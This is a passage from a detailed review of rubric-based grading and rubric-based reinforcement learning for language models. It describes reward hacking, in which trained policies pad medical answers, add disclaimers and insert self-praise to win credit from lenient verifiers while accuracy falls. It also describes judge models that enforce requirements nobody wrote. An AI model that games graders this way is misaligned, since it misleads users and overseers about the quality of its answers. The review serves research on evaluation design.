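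Few people would want to grade a memo against 400 criteria, so a program ranked them. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the practitioners' criteria. A second program that could see the practitioners' list picked 60 that covered 87.6%, as much as all 400 did. The model had therefore written most of the right criteria, but the first program ranked many of them too low.

The program ranked each criterion by how much it resembled others in the pool. Its score was the average similarity between the criterion and its five nearest neighbours:

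s(c) = [sim(c, c₁) + sim(c, c₂) + … + sim(c, c₅)] / 5.

Suppose the model has written the criterion "states the total contract value" in six slightly different ways. Each version has a similarity of 0.9 to the other five, so each scores 0.9. Another criterion requires noticing that the text mentions seven retention bonuses while a table lists six. Its nearest neighbours in the pool have a similarity of only 0.4, so it scores 0.4. All six versions of the obvious criterion rank above it, although five of them add nothing.

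Repetition suggests that a criterion is relevant, but it is weak evidence that the criterion adds anything new. A language model asked to prune the pool removed useful criteria, and the pruned list did worse than the whole pool on a measure that combines coverage and relevance. Writing more criteria by searching the documents in the same ways raised coverage by at most 1.5 points, while each new way of searching raised it by 6 to 10.

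The exact figures could easily change, because the study used only four test tasks and the model that wrote the criteria also decided, with no human check, which ones matched the practitioners'. The gap also depends on the ranking method, and a better one might close much of it. Still, the top 60 left out about 65% of the practitioners' criteria. If flaws were spread evenly over those criteria, that would exceed the 57% above which a list does more harm than good in the invented example from the beginning.

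### Answers turned around, cut and padded

Another way to test a grader is to damage an answer on purpose and see whether the score falls. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for doing this, reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of the answer, or pads it with irrelevant text. Its developers tested two widely used rubric-based grading systems, one for medical questions and one for general ones. The graders reliably caught the reversed answers but often failed to penalise the padded ones.

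The results can be explained by how each kind of damage affects the verdicts. If an answer meets the criterion "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts three days", reversing that advice changes the verdict from "yes" to "no". Removing the advice should do the same, but removing a sentence that no criterion covers would leave the score unchanged. Padding leaves every required statement in place, so it does not lower the score unless a criterion penalises irrelevant text.

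The success on reversed answers is consistent with the tied scores that Farrow and colleagues found, because a reversed answer contradicts what the criteria require, while a single wrong dose may not.

Padding is easier to cover in a checklist than a factual error such as a wrong dose. The negative criteria in *ResearchRubrics* cover digressions, and one such criterion covers padding of any kind. A criterion against false statements is just as short, but a grader must know a lot to apply it.

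### One rubric or many small questions

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of giving the same criteria to a judge. In the simplest, the judge gets the whole rubric, including a description of each score, and returns one score. In the item-list method, the judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each required element, and a program adds up the answers. In the decomposition method, a model first splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria. Two other methods use software to rewrite the instructions.

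Dev and colleagues tested the methods on school essays, answers to biology questions, attempts to get harmful material out of chatbots, and records of models trying to order DNA. They measured how closely each judge's scores matched the experts' scores. The single rubric did best overall, and the decomposed rubric was consistently worse than simpler methods. Item lists had no consistent advantage, though Dev and colleagues think they may help with smaller models or with tasks that have many required elements.

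The report's most prominent result is that the single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with other judge models. Those models also used a single rubric, so the result doesn't show the benefit of one form of rubric over another. It also doesn't show whether a judge does better with criteria than without, because every method had criteria.

The ranking of the methods still fits the idea that a checklist leaves something out, because a judge that gives one score for a whole essay can lower it for a flaw that the rubric doesn't mention. It also fits Sadler's complaint that finely divided judgements are hard to put back together. But the decomposed rubric may have done badly for other reasons. The researchers tuned its weights on 85 artificial answers, and the weights may have been wrong. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku,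 which did no extended reasoning before they answered.

Peng and colleagues found an advantage in asking judges about each criterion separately. All six judges they tested on long records of a model writing code became less accurate once a single request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The number of criteria made little difference when the judges graded research reports.

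The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Peng and colleagues checked whether each verdict was correct, while Dev and colleagues checked whether the final score matched an expert's opinion of the answer. A judge can get every verdict right and still produce a final score that no expert would give.

Other research favours checklists: Chen and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which checklists derived from a user's instructions did better than reward models, which give an answer a single score without stated criteria. Like the gains in RubricBench, this is an improvement in overall performance, which can hide worse results on flaws the checklist omits.

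### Judges that add their own requirements

Judges sometimes enforce requirements that nobody wrote, so a list of criteria doesn't narrow their attention completely. Peng and colleagues found that leading judges made two main kinds of mistakes. They accepted partial evidence as enough, or they added requirements to the criterion, such as particular wording or an explanation.

When GPT-5.4 checked coding work, it often made the second mistake, treating optional conditions as compulsory and enforcing conditions that didn't apply. Suppose a criterion says that an assistant must run the tests if it edits a file. An assistant that edits nothing has broken no rule, but an overly strict judge may fail it for not running the tests. With research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict judge. Peng and colleagues don't report how common each kind of mistake was, but they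 report that the leading judges rarely made the same mistakes, so the problem depends a good deal on the judge.

A judge that adds a requirement to a criterion can catch an error the criterion misses. In the ear-infection example, a judge might read "recommends pain relief" as "recommends pain relief that is safe for a child" and reject the answer that recommends aspirin. Another judge might read it as "recommends acetaminophen" and reject a correct answer that suggests ibuprofen. Peng's benchmark would count both rejections as mistakes because its human labels follow the criterion as written, so a judge would score higher on a benchmark of this kind by accepting the aspirin answer.

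Judges also add criteria when answers tie on the list. In one RubricBench case, two answers about how much water to drink met every criterion on the human-written list. The judge chose one because it fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which wasn't on the list. The judge had to pick one, so this doesn't show that it would have looked beyond the list without a tie.

A rubric can also be incomplete because it leaves out how much each criterion matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to get to a campus. One answer meets two of the four criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The other meets the remaining two by recommending a single way and using no more than 12 words. If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If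 the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

Pan and colleagues gave judges the exact results on every criterion and told them not to name a winner if each answer was better on something. The instructions explicitly ruled out deciding by majority. Six models, running without extended reasoning, still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases a judge chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, and that answer was always the one ahead on more criteria.

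Models that could reason before judging broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't tell a model which criterion has priority if the rubric doesn't specify it. When GPT-6.1-sol judged actual answers using a rubric that set no priorities, it named a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

### What a judge model can fail to notice

A person can miss an error because they never looked at it, but a judge model normally has the entire answer in its input. If the model gives a verdict on one criterion and doesn't mention a hundredfold overdose, it may lack the medical knowledge to recognise the overdose under any instructions. Or it may be able to recognise the overdose but fail to do so while answering a question about something else. The third possibility, and the only one that resembles an unrecorded flaw, is that it registers the overdose in some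 form but leaves it out because the instructions asked for one verdict.

The score is the same in all three cases, so Farrow's tied scores, RubricBench's percentages and the padded answers in *RubricRobustness* can't show which one occurred. In some training experiments, judges with and without a rubric have given opposite verdicts. A difference like this shows that the rubric changed the result, but not how.

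In another RubricBench case, the list required complete replacement code. The judge wrote that one of the answers failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it had a better explanation. From the verdict alone, the judge would have appeared to overlook the flaw.

But explanations are only partial evidence. A judge asked to justify its verdict on one criterion isn't being asked about unrelated errors, so leaving one out is weak evidence that the judge missed it. The reasons it gives may also differ from what produced the verdict. Pan and colleagues say that their findings describe what judges output, not the judges' internal reasoning or intent.

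Experimenters can have the same model grade the same answer repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, which they can't do with people. They could ask it for verdicts on the listed criteria alone, for verdicts plus any other concerns, and for concerns without a list. If the judge never mentions the overdose, it probably can't recognise it, and changing the list's format won't help. If it mentions the overdose only when there is no list, the list has probably narrowed its attention. If it mentions the overdose whenever it is asked for concerns, the original form may have lacked a place to report it, although asking for concerns also tells the judge to look for them.

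## Training a model on an incomplete rubric, 2025 and 2026

A grader that misses an error gives the answer a better mark than it deserves. If the grader's marks are used to train a model, and answers with a flaw the rubric doesn't list keep scoring well, the model will produce that flaw more often.

### From verdicts to rewards

Let s be the judge model's verdict on a criterion, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the criterion's weight. For a rubric with n criteria, the reward is

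R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics are comparable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to train models on medical and science questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and leaves out criteria at random during training.

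Researchers call the model in training the policy. In a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each question, often 16. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

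Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine cover required content, such as a cause, a treatment or a warning sign, and the tenth is that the answer contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer meets five of the content criteria and the tenth, for a reward of 0.6. A padded answer fails the tenth because it includes a false claim, but it meets eight of the content criteria and gets 0.8.

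If eight of the 16 answers are short and eight are padded, the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The padded answers have an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, so the policy learns to pad. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were 0.71 and 0.69, because the method divides by the standard deviation. A small preference for padding can therefore have a large effect if it is consistent.

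The rubric's author could give the tenth criterion more weight. If its weight is w and each of the others has weight 1, the short answer earns 5 + w points and the padded one earns 8, so the short answer wins only if w is more than 3. Even then, the tenth criterion is a single yes-or-no judgment, so false claims after the first do not lower the score further, while each extra piece of content can still earn a point. Without the tenth criterion, the padded answer would win by 8/9 to 5/9.

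A judge's random mistakes matter less, since over thousands of questions they should favour short answers about as often as padded ones. A gap doesn't average out if most of the rubrics share it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a test of a real rubric reward before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. These last two changes are negligible, because even paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about a point.

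### The gains reported in 2025

The first results from rubric training were good. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with seven billion parameters, using rubrics that OpenAI models wrote from reference answers. GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and applied the rubrics. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on the judge's overall ratings, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so an increase from 20 to 26 points is a 30% gain.

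In the version that achieved these results, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted-sum formula, so it could take points off for unlisted faults. Gunjal's group found that a model trained with the weighted sum also beat the original model, but described fixed weights as potentially brittle.

Some of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench questions, a model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge had a reference answer. A model trained with rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one. So rubrics added about 8 points without references and about 4 points with them.

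HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main test. Those scores would not reveal a flaw that HealthBench's criteria omit or a trick that fools GPT-4o-mini. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have right answers.

Gunjal and colleagues also included "pitfall" criteria for mistakes to avoid. Removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that good pitfall criteria are hard to generate because doing so requires anticipating the model's most common or serious mistakes.

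One of their sample rubrics suggests another reason. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The only pitfall the rubric lists is failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly. An answer can avoid this by adding a warning, so the criterion, like most of the others, rewards more content.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues compared training with and without a list more directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). The large model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 user instructions and listed the ways an answer could fail. It then scored pairs of answers against these checklists, with help from small programs for items such as whether a text contains a given word. They trained a smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each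 pair.

This improved the smaller model on all five benchmarks, which covered precise instructions and general conversation. On InFoBench, the share of requirements it met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the same large model judged the answers without a checklist, training lowered that share to 76.1%. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

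These results are good evidence that a list can improve a judge's scores enough to train a better model, much as model-written lists helped judges in RubricBench. But early versions of the training sometimes led the model to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information", and suit the context.

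Their checklists were also weak on safety, which user instructions rarely mention. On a test's safety questions, checklist scores picked the better of two answers 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork-27B, a reward model that uses no checklist. The researchers say their method isn't a substitute for safety training.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards*, investigates how such training goes wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria. They ran each training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from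 OpenAI.

A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results but took no part in training. If the verifier and the panel grade the same criterion differently, the verifier has probably made an error. If the panel rates one answer higher with the rubric and the other higher without it, the rubric itself may be at fault.

In the first comparison, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both. To see whether the policy was exploiting the verifier's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit, and calculated how much of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

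With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy's training reward kept rising, but the panel's scores levelled off. Researchers call this reward hacking, raising the training score without improving the quality it stands for. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or implied something it should have stated. They also accepted passages that were on the right topic but did not make the required point.

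Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this leniency in *MetaRubric*, which presents their own method for revising rubrics during training. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and the figure for the newer GPT-5.4-mini was 69.8%.

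A more careful verifier can reduce these errors, which concern listed flaws, but it can't add a reward for anything the rubric leaves out.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

For the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical model trained with the stronger verifier. The panel compared this model's answers to 500 questions with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

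The panel also rated each answer on several qualities without the rubric, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

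Only completeness improved. All three judges agreed on the direction of the changes in completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The science model trained with the stronger verifier did better, losing 0.31 points in overall quality, but it won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

The rubric clearly changed how the panel ranked the answers, but the false claims that training added could have gone either unnoticed or unrecorded.

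### Things to include and things to avoid

The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria, for things to include, had 90.2% of the total weight. Absence-based criteria, for things to avoid, had 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither category. On a typical rubric from this collection, an answer could fail every absence-based criterion and still get a reward of about 0.9.

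Criteria that require the answer to be free of errors had only 3.6% of the weight. This imbalance is understandable, since good content is easier to list than every possible error.

That figure understates how much correctness counted. About half of the weight was on criteria that call for specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer that gets this wrong loses the credit, but a false statement about something else may not lower the score.

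During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements improved much less, from 21.1% to 33.7%. This is what one would expect if the model was learning the easiest ways to earn credit, since it can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

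The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and made more factual claims, including more false ones. When the model met more presence-based criteria on a given question, its answer usually contained more claims (r = 0.44) and somewhat more false ones (r = 0.20), but the proportion of false claims did not change with the number of criteria met (r = −0.01). The trained model may therefore be about as reliable per sentence as before and make more mistakes because it writes more sentences.

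Under the panel's instructions, judges give a correctness score of 5 to an answer with one or two false claims and a 3 to an answer with three or four. If the judges followed this scale, a fall of 0.85 points means roughly one extra false claim per answer. That matters in a medical answer, but it is a smaller loss than "less correct" could easily suggest.

A rubric score can depend heavily on knowing the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the criteria before it answered, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the criteria, training with the weaker verifier never raised the score above 0.38. The untrained model could evidently write most of the required content and had left it out because the question didn't ask for it. Some of that content must have been valuable, but a short answer without it is not necessarily worse for the person who asked.

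### How far to trust the comparison

The rubric-free judges were still told to rate conciseness and relevance as well as completeness, and to pay special attention to false claims. They were also told to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Mahmoud's group had good reasons for that rule, but it closely describes how the trained and untrained models differed. With a more neutral prompt, the untrained model might have won by less.

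The result was also weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and absence-based ones have 22.5% of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the same trained model with the original on HealthBench questions. Judging without rubrics, the panel preferred the original model on 407 (57%) of the 718 questions with a clear winner under both methods. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller loss fits the theory that missing absence-based criteria cause the harm, but the theory is about the rubrics used in training, which were the same in both tests. HealthBench's questions may instead have prompted less padding, since answers to them grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8.

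The study included only one training run for each combination of subject and verifier, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs. As Mahmoud's group acknowledges, the evidence that presence-based criteria caused the errors is also correlational. Rubric scores, length and false claims all rose during training, but something else about the training could have caused the errors. A stronger test would be to train the same model on two sets of rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to things to avoid.

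### Missing criteria, or the way scores add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the closest replication. The researchers trained two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a different verifier and ran each main experiment three times. They then scored the medical answers against the ordinary HealthBench criteria for each question and against a second set of HealthBench criteria, which they had kept out of training. Physicians had agreed on this second set, which covers such things as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear.

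With the weighted sum, the smaller model's score on the ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' agreed criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers retrained the model to track this decline and found that most of it happened within the first 50 of 300 steps. A trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

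Two other models then compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The figures below give the percentage of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and cases where the judge changed its mind when the answers swapped places:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
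| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In medicine, both judges agreed with Mahmoud's panel. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. The science results cast the most doubt on this kind of evidence, because the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the same answers. One model's verdict on which answers are better overall may depend as much on that model as on the answers.

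*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud's explanation and blames the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision by adding easier content. The researchers kept the same criteria but had the verifier give one score for the whole list. The trained model then scored 36.7 on the criteria the physicians agreed on, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum. When the researchers instead grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the score was 34.9. Limiting answer length made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed the score, which was 27.1.

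This is good evidence that adding up the verdicts does harm, but it doesn't rule out missing criteria as a cause. A score of 36.7 recovers only 38% of the loss, leaving the model far worse on this measure than before training. Some of that recovery could come from the verifier taking points off for unlisted faults. Grouping the criteria is a cleaner test of the effect of adding up verdicts, and it recovered about a third of the loss.

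The editing experiment also partly supports Mahmoud's explanation. The unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward because no criterion prohibited it, and a better way of combining the existing verdicts would not change that. But if a criterion covered the deleted recommendation and the reward still barely fell, the sum gave that criterion too little weight.

### Why training can help and harm at once

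The gains reported in 2025 and the losses reported in 2026 can occur in the same run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger verifier, the model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 31.6%, the kind of gain that Gunjal and colleagues had reported. But when the panel judged the answers without rubrics, it usually preferred the untrained model.

The studies also make different comparisons. Gunjal's headline figures compare a rubric with a cruder reward, while Mahmoud's compare a trained model with the same model before training. A rubric could be a better reward than an overall rating and still make the answers worse in some respects than they were before training. Viswanathan's experiment also included the model before training, and training with the checklist improved its results on every benchmark.

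A requirement against excessive or off-topic material probably helped protect Viswanathan's training. It applied to every question at full weight and covered the fault that grew most in Mahmoud's experiment. Using a fixed set of answers that the model had written beforehand probably helped too. In Mahmoud's experiment the policy kept writing new answers as it changed, so training had more opportunity to reinforce the kinds of padding that earned credit.

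The tasks also differed. A short checklist can cover nearly everything that matters when a user asks for a sentence containing the word "dense", but not when a user asks about a feverish baby, where the most useful answer may leave out most of what could be said.

Multiple-choice tests give a partial check on whether rubric training improves anything besides rubric scores, because longer answers don't earn more marks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the smaller model trained with the weighted sum rose from 41.1% to 44.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but fell from 65.2% to 62.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Scores on single benchmarks varied considerably between training runs, so neither change is strong evidence on its own, though the science gain is in the same direction as Gunjal's.

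### What people have checked

Human graders have played a small part in this research, mostly checking whether models apply criteria correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. The panel members scored about 80 out of 100 on an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. This supports the finding that the weaker verifier gave credit too easily, but it doesn't test the finding that the trained model's answers were worse overall, because the experts also judged one criterion at a time.

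*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' on HealthBench's agreed criteria, which are again written criteria. The model scored 0.62 on a similar measure, close to the average physician's 0.65, but did worse on criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also checked their automatic judge by hand. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training, using the judge's rubrics and guidelines. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they used the same rubrics as the judge, their scores could have matched this closely even if the rubrics had a gap.

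Neither Mahmoud's study nor its closest replication had people compare, without a rubric, answers from before and after training. In medicine, clinicians could do this blind, marking false or dangerous statements separately from padding. If they preferred the answers from before training, the result would no longer depend on language models' judgments. If they preferred the trained model's longer answers, the model judges would have exaggerated the damage by penalizing length, though the marked errors would still show whether training had made the advice less safe.

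## Ways to catch what the list leaves out

A missing criterion is easiest to add before anyone grades with the list. After that, graders can still report flaws outside the list if the form has room for them, and developers who train a model on the scores can add criteria as its answers change. Several remedies for bad rubric scores address other problems, such as a judge that gives credit too easily, and the aspirin answer would still get full marks under them.

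### Attacking the list with bad answers

One way to find a gap is to write the worst answer that still meets every criterion. Someone who tried this with the ear-infection list might write an answer that recommends aspirin, and could then change "recommends pain relief" to "recommends pain relief that is safe for a child".

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to find and fix gaps in rubrics. One model writes a rubric from the question. An attacking model then writes an answer that should fail the task but meet every criterion, and explains what is wrong with it. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a quality judge, which doesn't see the criteria, checks that the fault is real and serious. If the attack passes both checks, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing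 model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location. An answer that put Paris on the Danube might still pass. An answer could contain an unlimited number of false statements, and each attack exposes only one or a few.

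Yang's group tested the rubrics by having a judge use them to choose between pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written straight from the question led to the right choice 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. After the attacks and repairs, accuracy rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%, and the revised rubrics did worse than the originals on two of the nine test sets. A team that does this by hand should probably write out the bad answers too, instead of just discussing what could go wrong.

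The attacks can expose vague criteria as well as missing ones, and these accuracy figures don't separate the two. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so better wording may account for much of the improvement.

Yang and colleagues also used the repaired rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 ordinary user questions, then tested the models on the hardest HealthBench cases. Accuracy scores rose by 0.4 to 3.2 points and communication scores by 2.5 to 3.6. Training with rubrics from the best rival method lowered all three models' communication scores. The gains are modest, but they were measured against criteria that physicians wrote and that were never used in training.

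The main weakness is that the same underlying model serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer. If the model hasn't learned that aspirin can harm a child, it won't produce an attack based on that risk, and it might reject one that a person suggested. A clinician could replace the model as quality judge for the most dangerous topics.

### Adding faults to avoid

A rubric's author can also add general criteria against known faults. *Rubric Dropout* mentions a method called RIFL that adds the same negative criteria to every rubric, and notes that someone has to write them. This addresses omission directly, but only for faults people already know about.

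Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested a similar approach by adding the general requirements that Viswanathan's group had used against off-topic material to human-written rubrics for training. On the researchers' own general questions, the trained model's score fell from 61.0 to 59.4. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. This is consistent with the requirements making the answers shorter and a little better for their length.

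### Room for other flaws during grading

A grader could read the answer and note any problems before seeing the list, so the list can't influence that reading. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nartker's volunteers missed about a third of the less specific targets when the question about them came last, and asking it first might prevent this. Commenting aloud might also help, since the Iowa observers who did so while reading chest films showed no satisfaction-of-search effect.

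With a judge model, the free reading has to be a separate request that leaves out the rubric. This can change the result. Mahmoud's panel reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric, although this doesn't show which verdict was right. The free reading adds a second reading of every answer, so a team might do it only for a sample or for the most dangerous topics.

An open item at the end of the form, such as "Is anything else wrong?", gives graders somewhere to record a flaw they have noticed. It probably doesn't help them notice more, because a general question at the end didn't seem to prompt Nartker's volunteers to search again. A more demanding item, like the one Kämmer's students had, might work better, for example "Write down the most serious problem that no criterion covers, or write 'none'."

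Open items also bring back the disagreement that lists are meant to remove. Peng's annotators, who were told not to add requirements of their own, agreed on 90% of verdicts. They would surely have agreed less if they had been asked to report anything else they disliked.

False alarms can be a bigger problem. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious unlisted flaw. With an open item, graders report 6 of these flaws but also mistakenly object to 18 of the 90 sound answers, so three quarters of the flagged answers are sound. The open item may still be worthwhile if a second grader checks the flags, because that person has to reread 24 answers instead of 100. Letting every objection lower the score automatically would be a mistake. Judge models may raise many more objections, since those in Kumar's study made about 12 false complaints per error-free answer.

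Better evidence supports adding an overall score to the itemised one, at least when the graders are people. In Regehr's study, surgeons' overall ratings carried information that their checklist scores lacked. But the auditors in Van Rinsum's study became more lenient after completing a list, so it may be safer to ask for the overall score before the list, or to get it from a different grader.

The two scores are most useful when they disagree. If the aspirin answer gets 100 on the list and 20 overall, its average of 60 makes it look merely mediocre. Sending any answer whose scores differ by more than 30 points to a second grader would catch it.

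Fan and Yoon use an overall judgement as a ceiling when training a model. Their judge scores each criterion, how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole (S), and the answer's quality (Q). The quality score is the lowest of three scores, for relevance, coherence and concision. All of these run from 0 to 1. If C is the combined score on the criteria, the rubric's part of the reward is

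min(C, S) × (1 + Q) / 2.

Suppose the aspirin answer meets every criterion, so C = 1, but the judge detects the danger and gives S = 0.2, with Q = 0.8. The reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, whereas without the ceiling it would be 0.9. An unsupported claim can therefore lower the reward even if no criterion mentions it, but only if the judge spots the problem. Fan and Yoon's full method raised scores on the hardest HealthBench cases by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary training with a fixed judge. The method also revises criteria, changes their weights and tests a separate model on the answer's contents, so that gain can't be attributed to the ceiling.

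Forms could also let graders work in any order, go back, and comment anywhere on the answer. This is worth trying because Seow found that people using a more restrictive aid identified fewer of the problems it didn't prompt them to look for, though his aids may have differed in more than whether they forced an order. The change would take little effort, although free comments are harder to add up than ticks.

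### New criteria from pairs of answers

Training changes a model's habits, so a rubric that covered the common faults at the start may miss new ones. Rezaei and colleagues report that another group saw a model praise its own answers during rubric training, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The praise tended to sway judges. Few people would have written a criterion against this beforehand.

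The OnlineRubrics method writes new criteria throughout training. At each step, the model in training and a comparison model each answer a question several times. The comparison model is either the original model or the version from the previous step. Another language model, o3-mini, reads eight pairs of answers together with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns the useful ones into criteria and gives them weights. It is also instructed to look for answers that exploit loopholes. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. The judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together before the model is updated.

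For example, the question might be how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion might be that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that rewards the useful addition or one that requires relevance.

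Rezaei's group also gives a mathematical reason to look for missing criteria. Suppose the true quality of an answer is

U = E + M,

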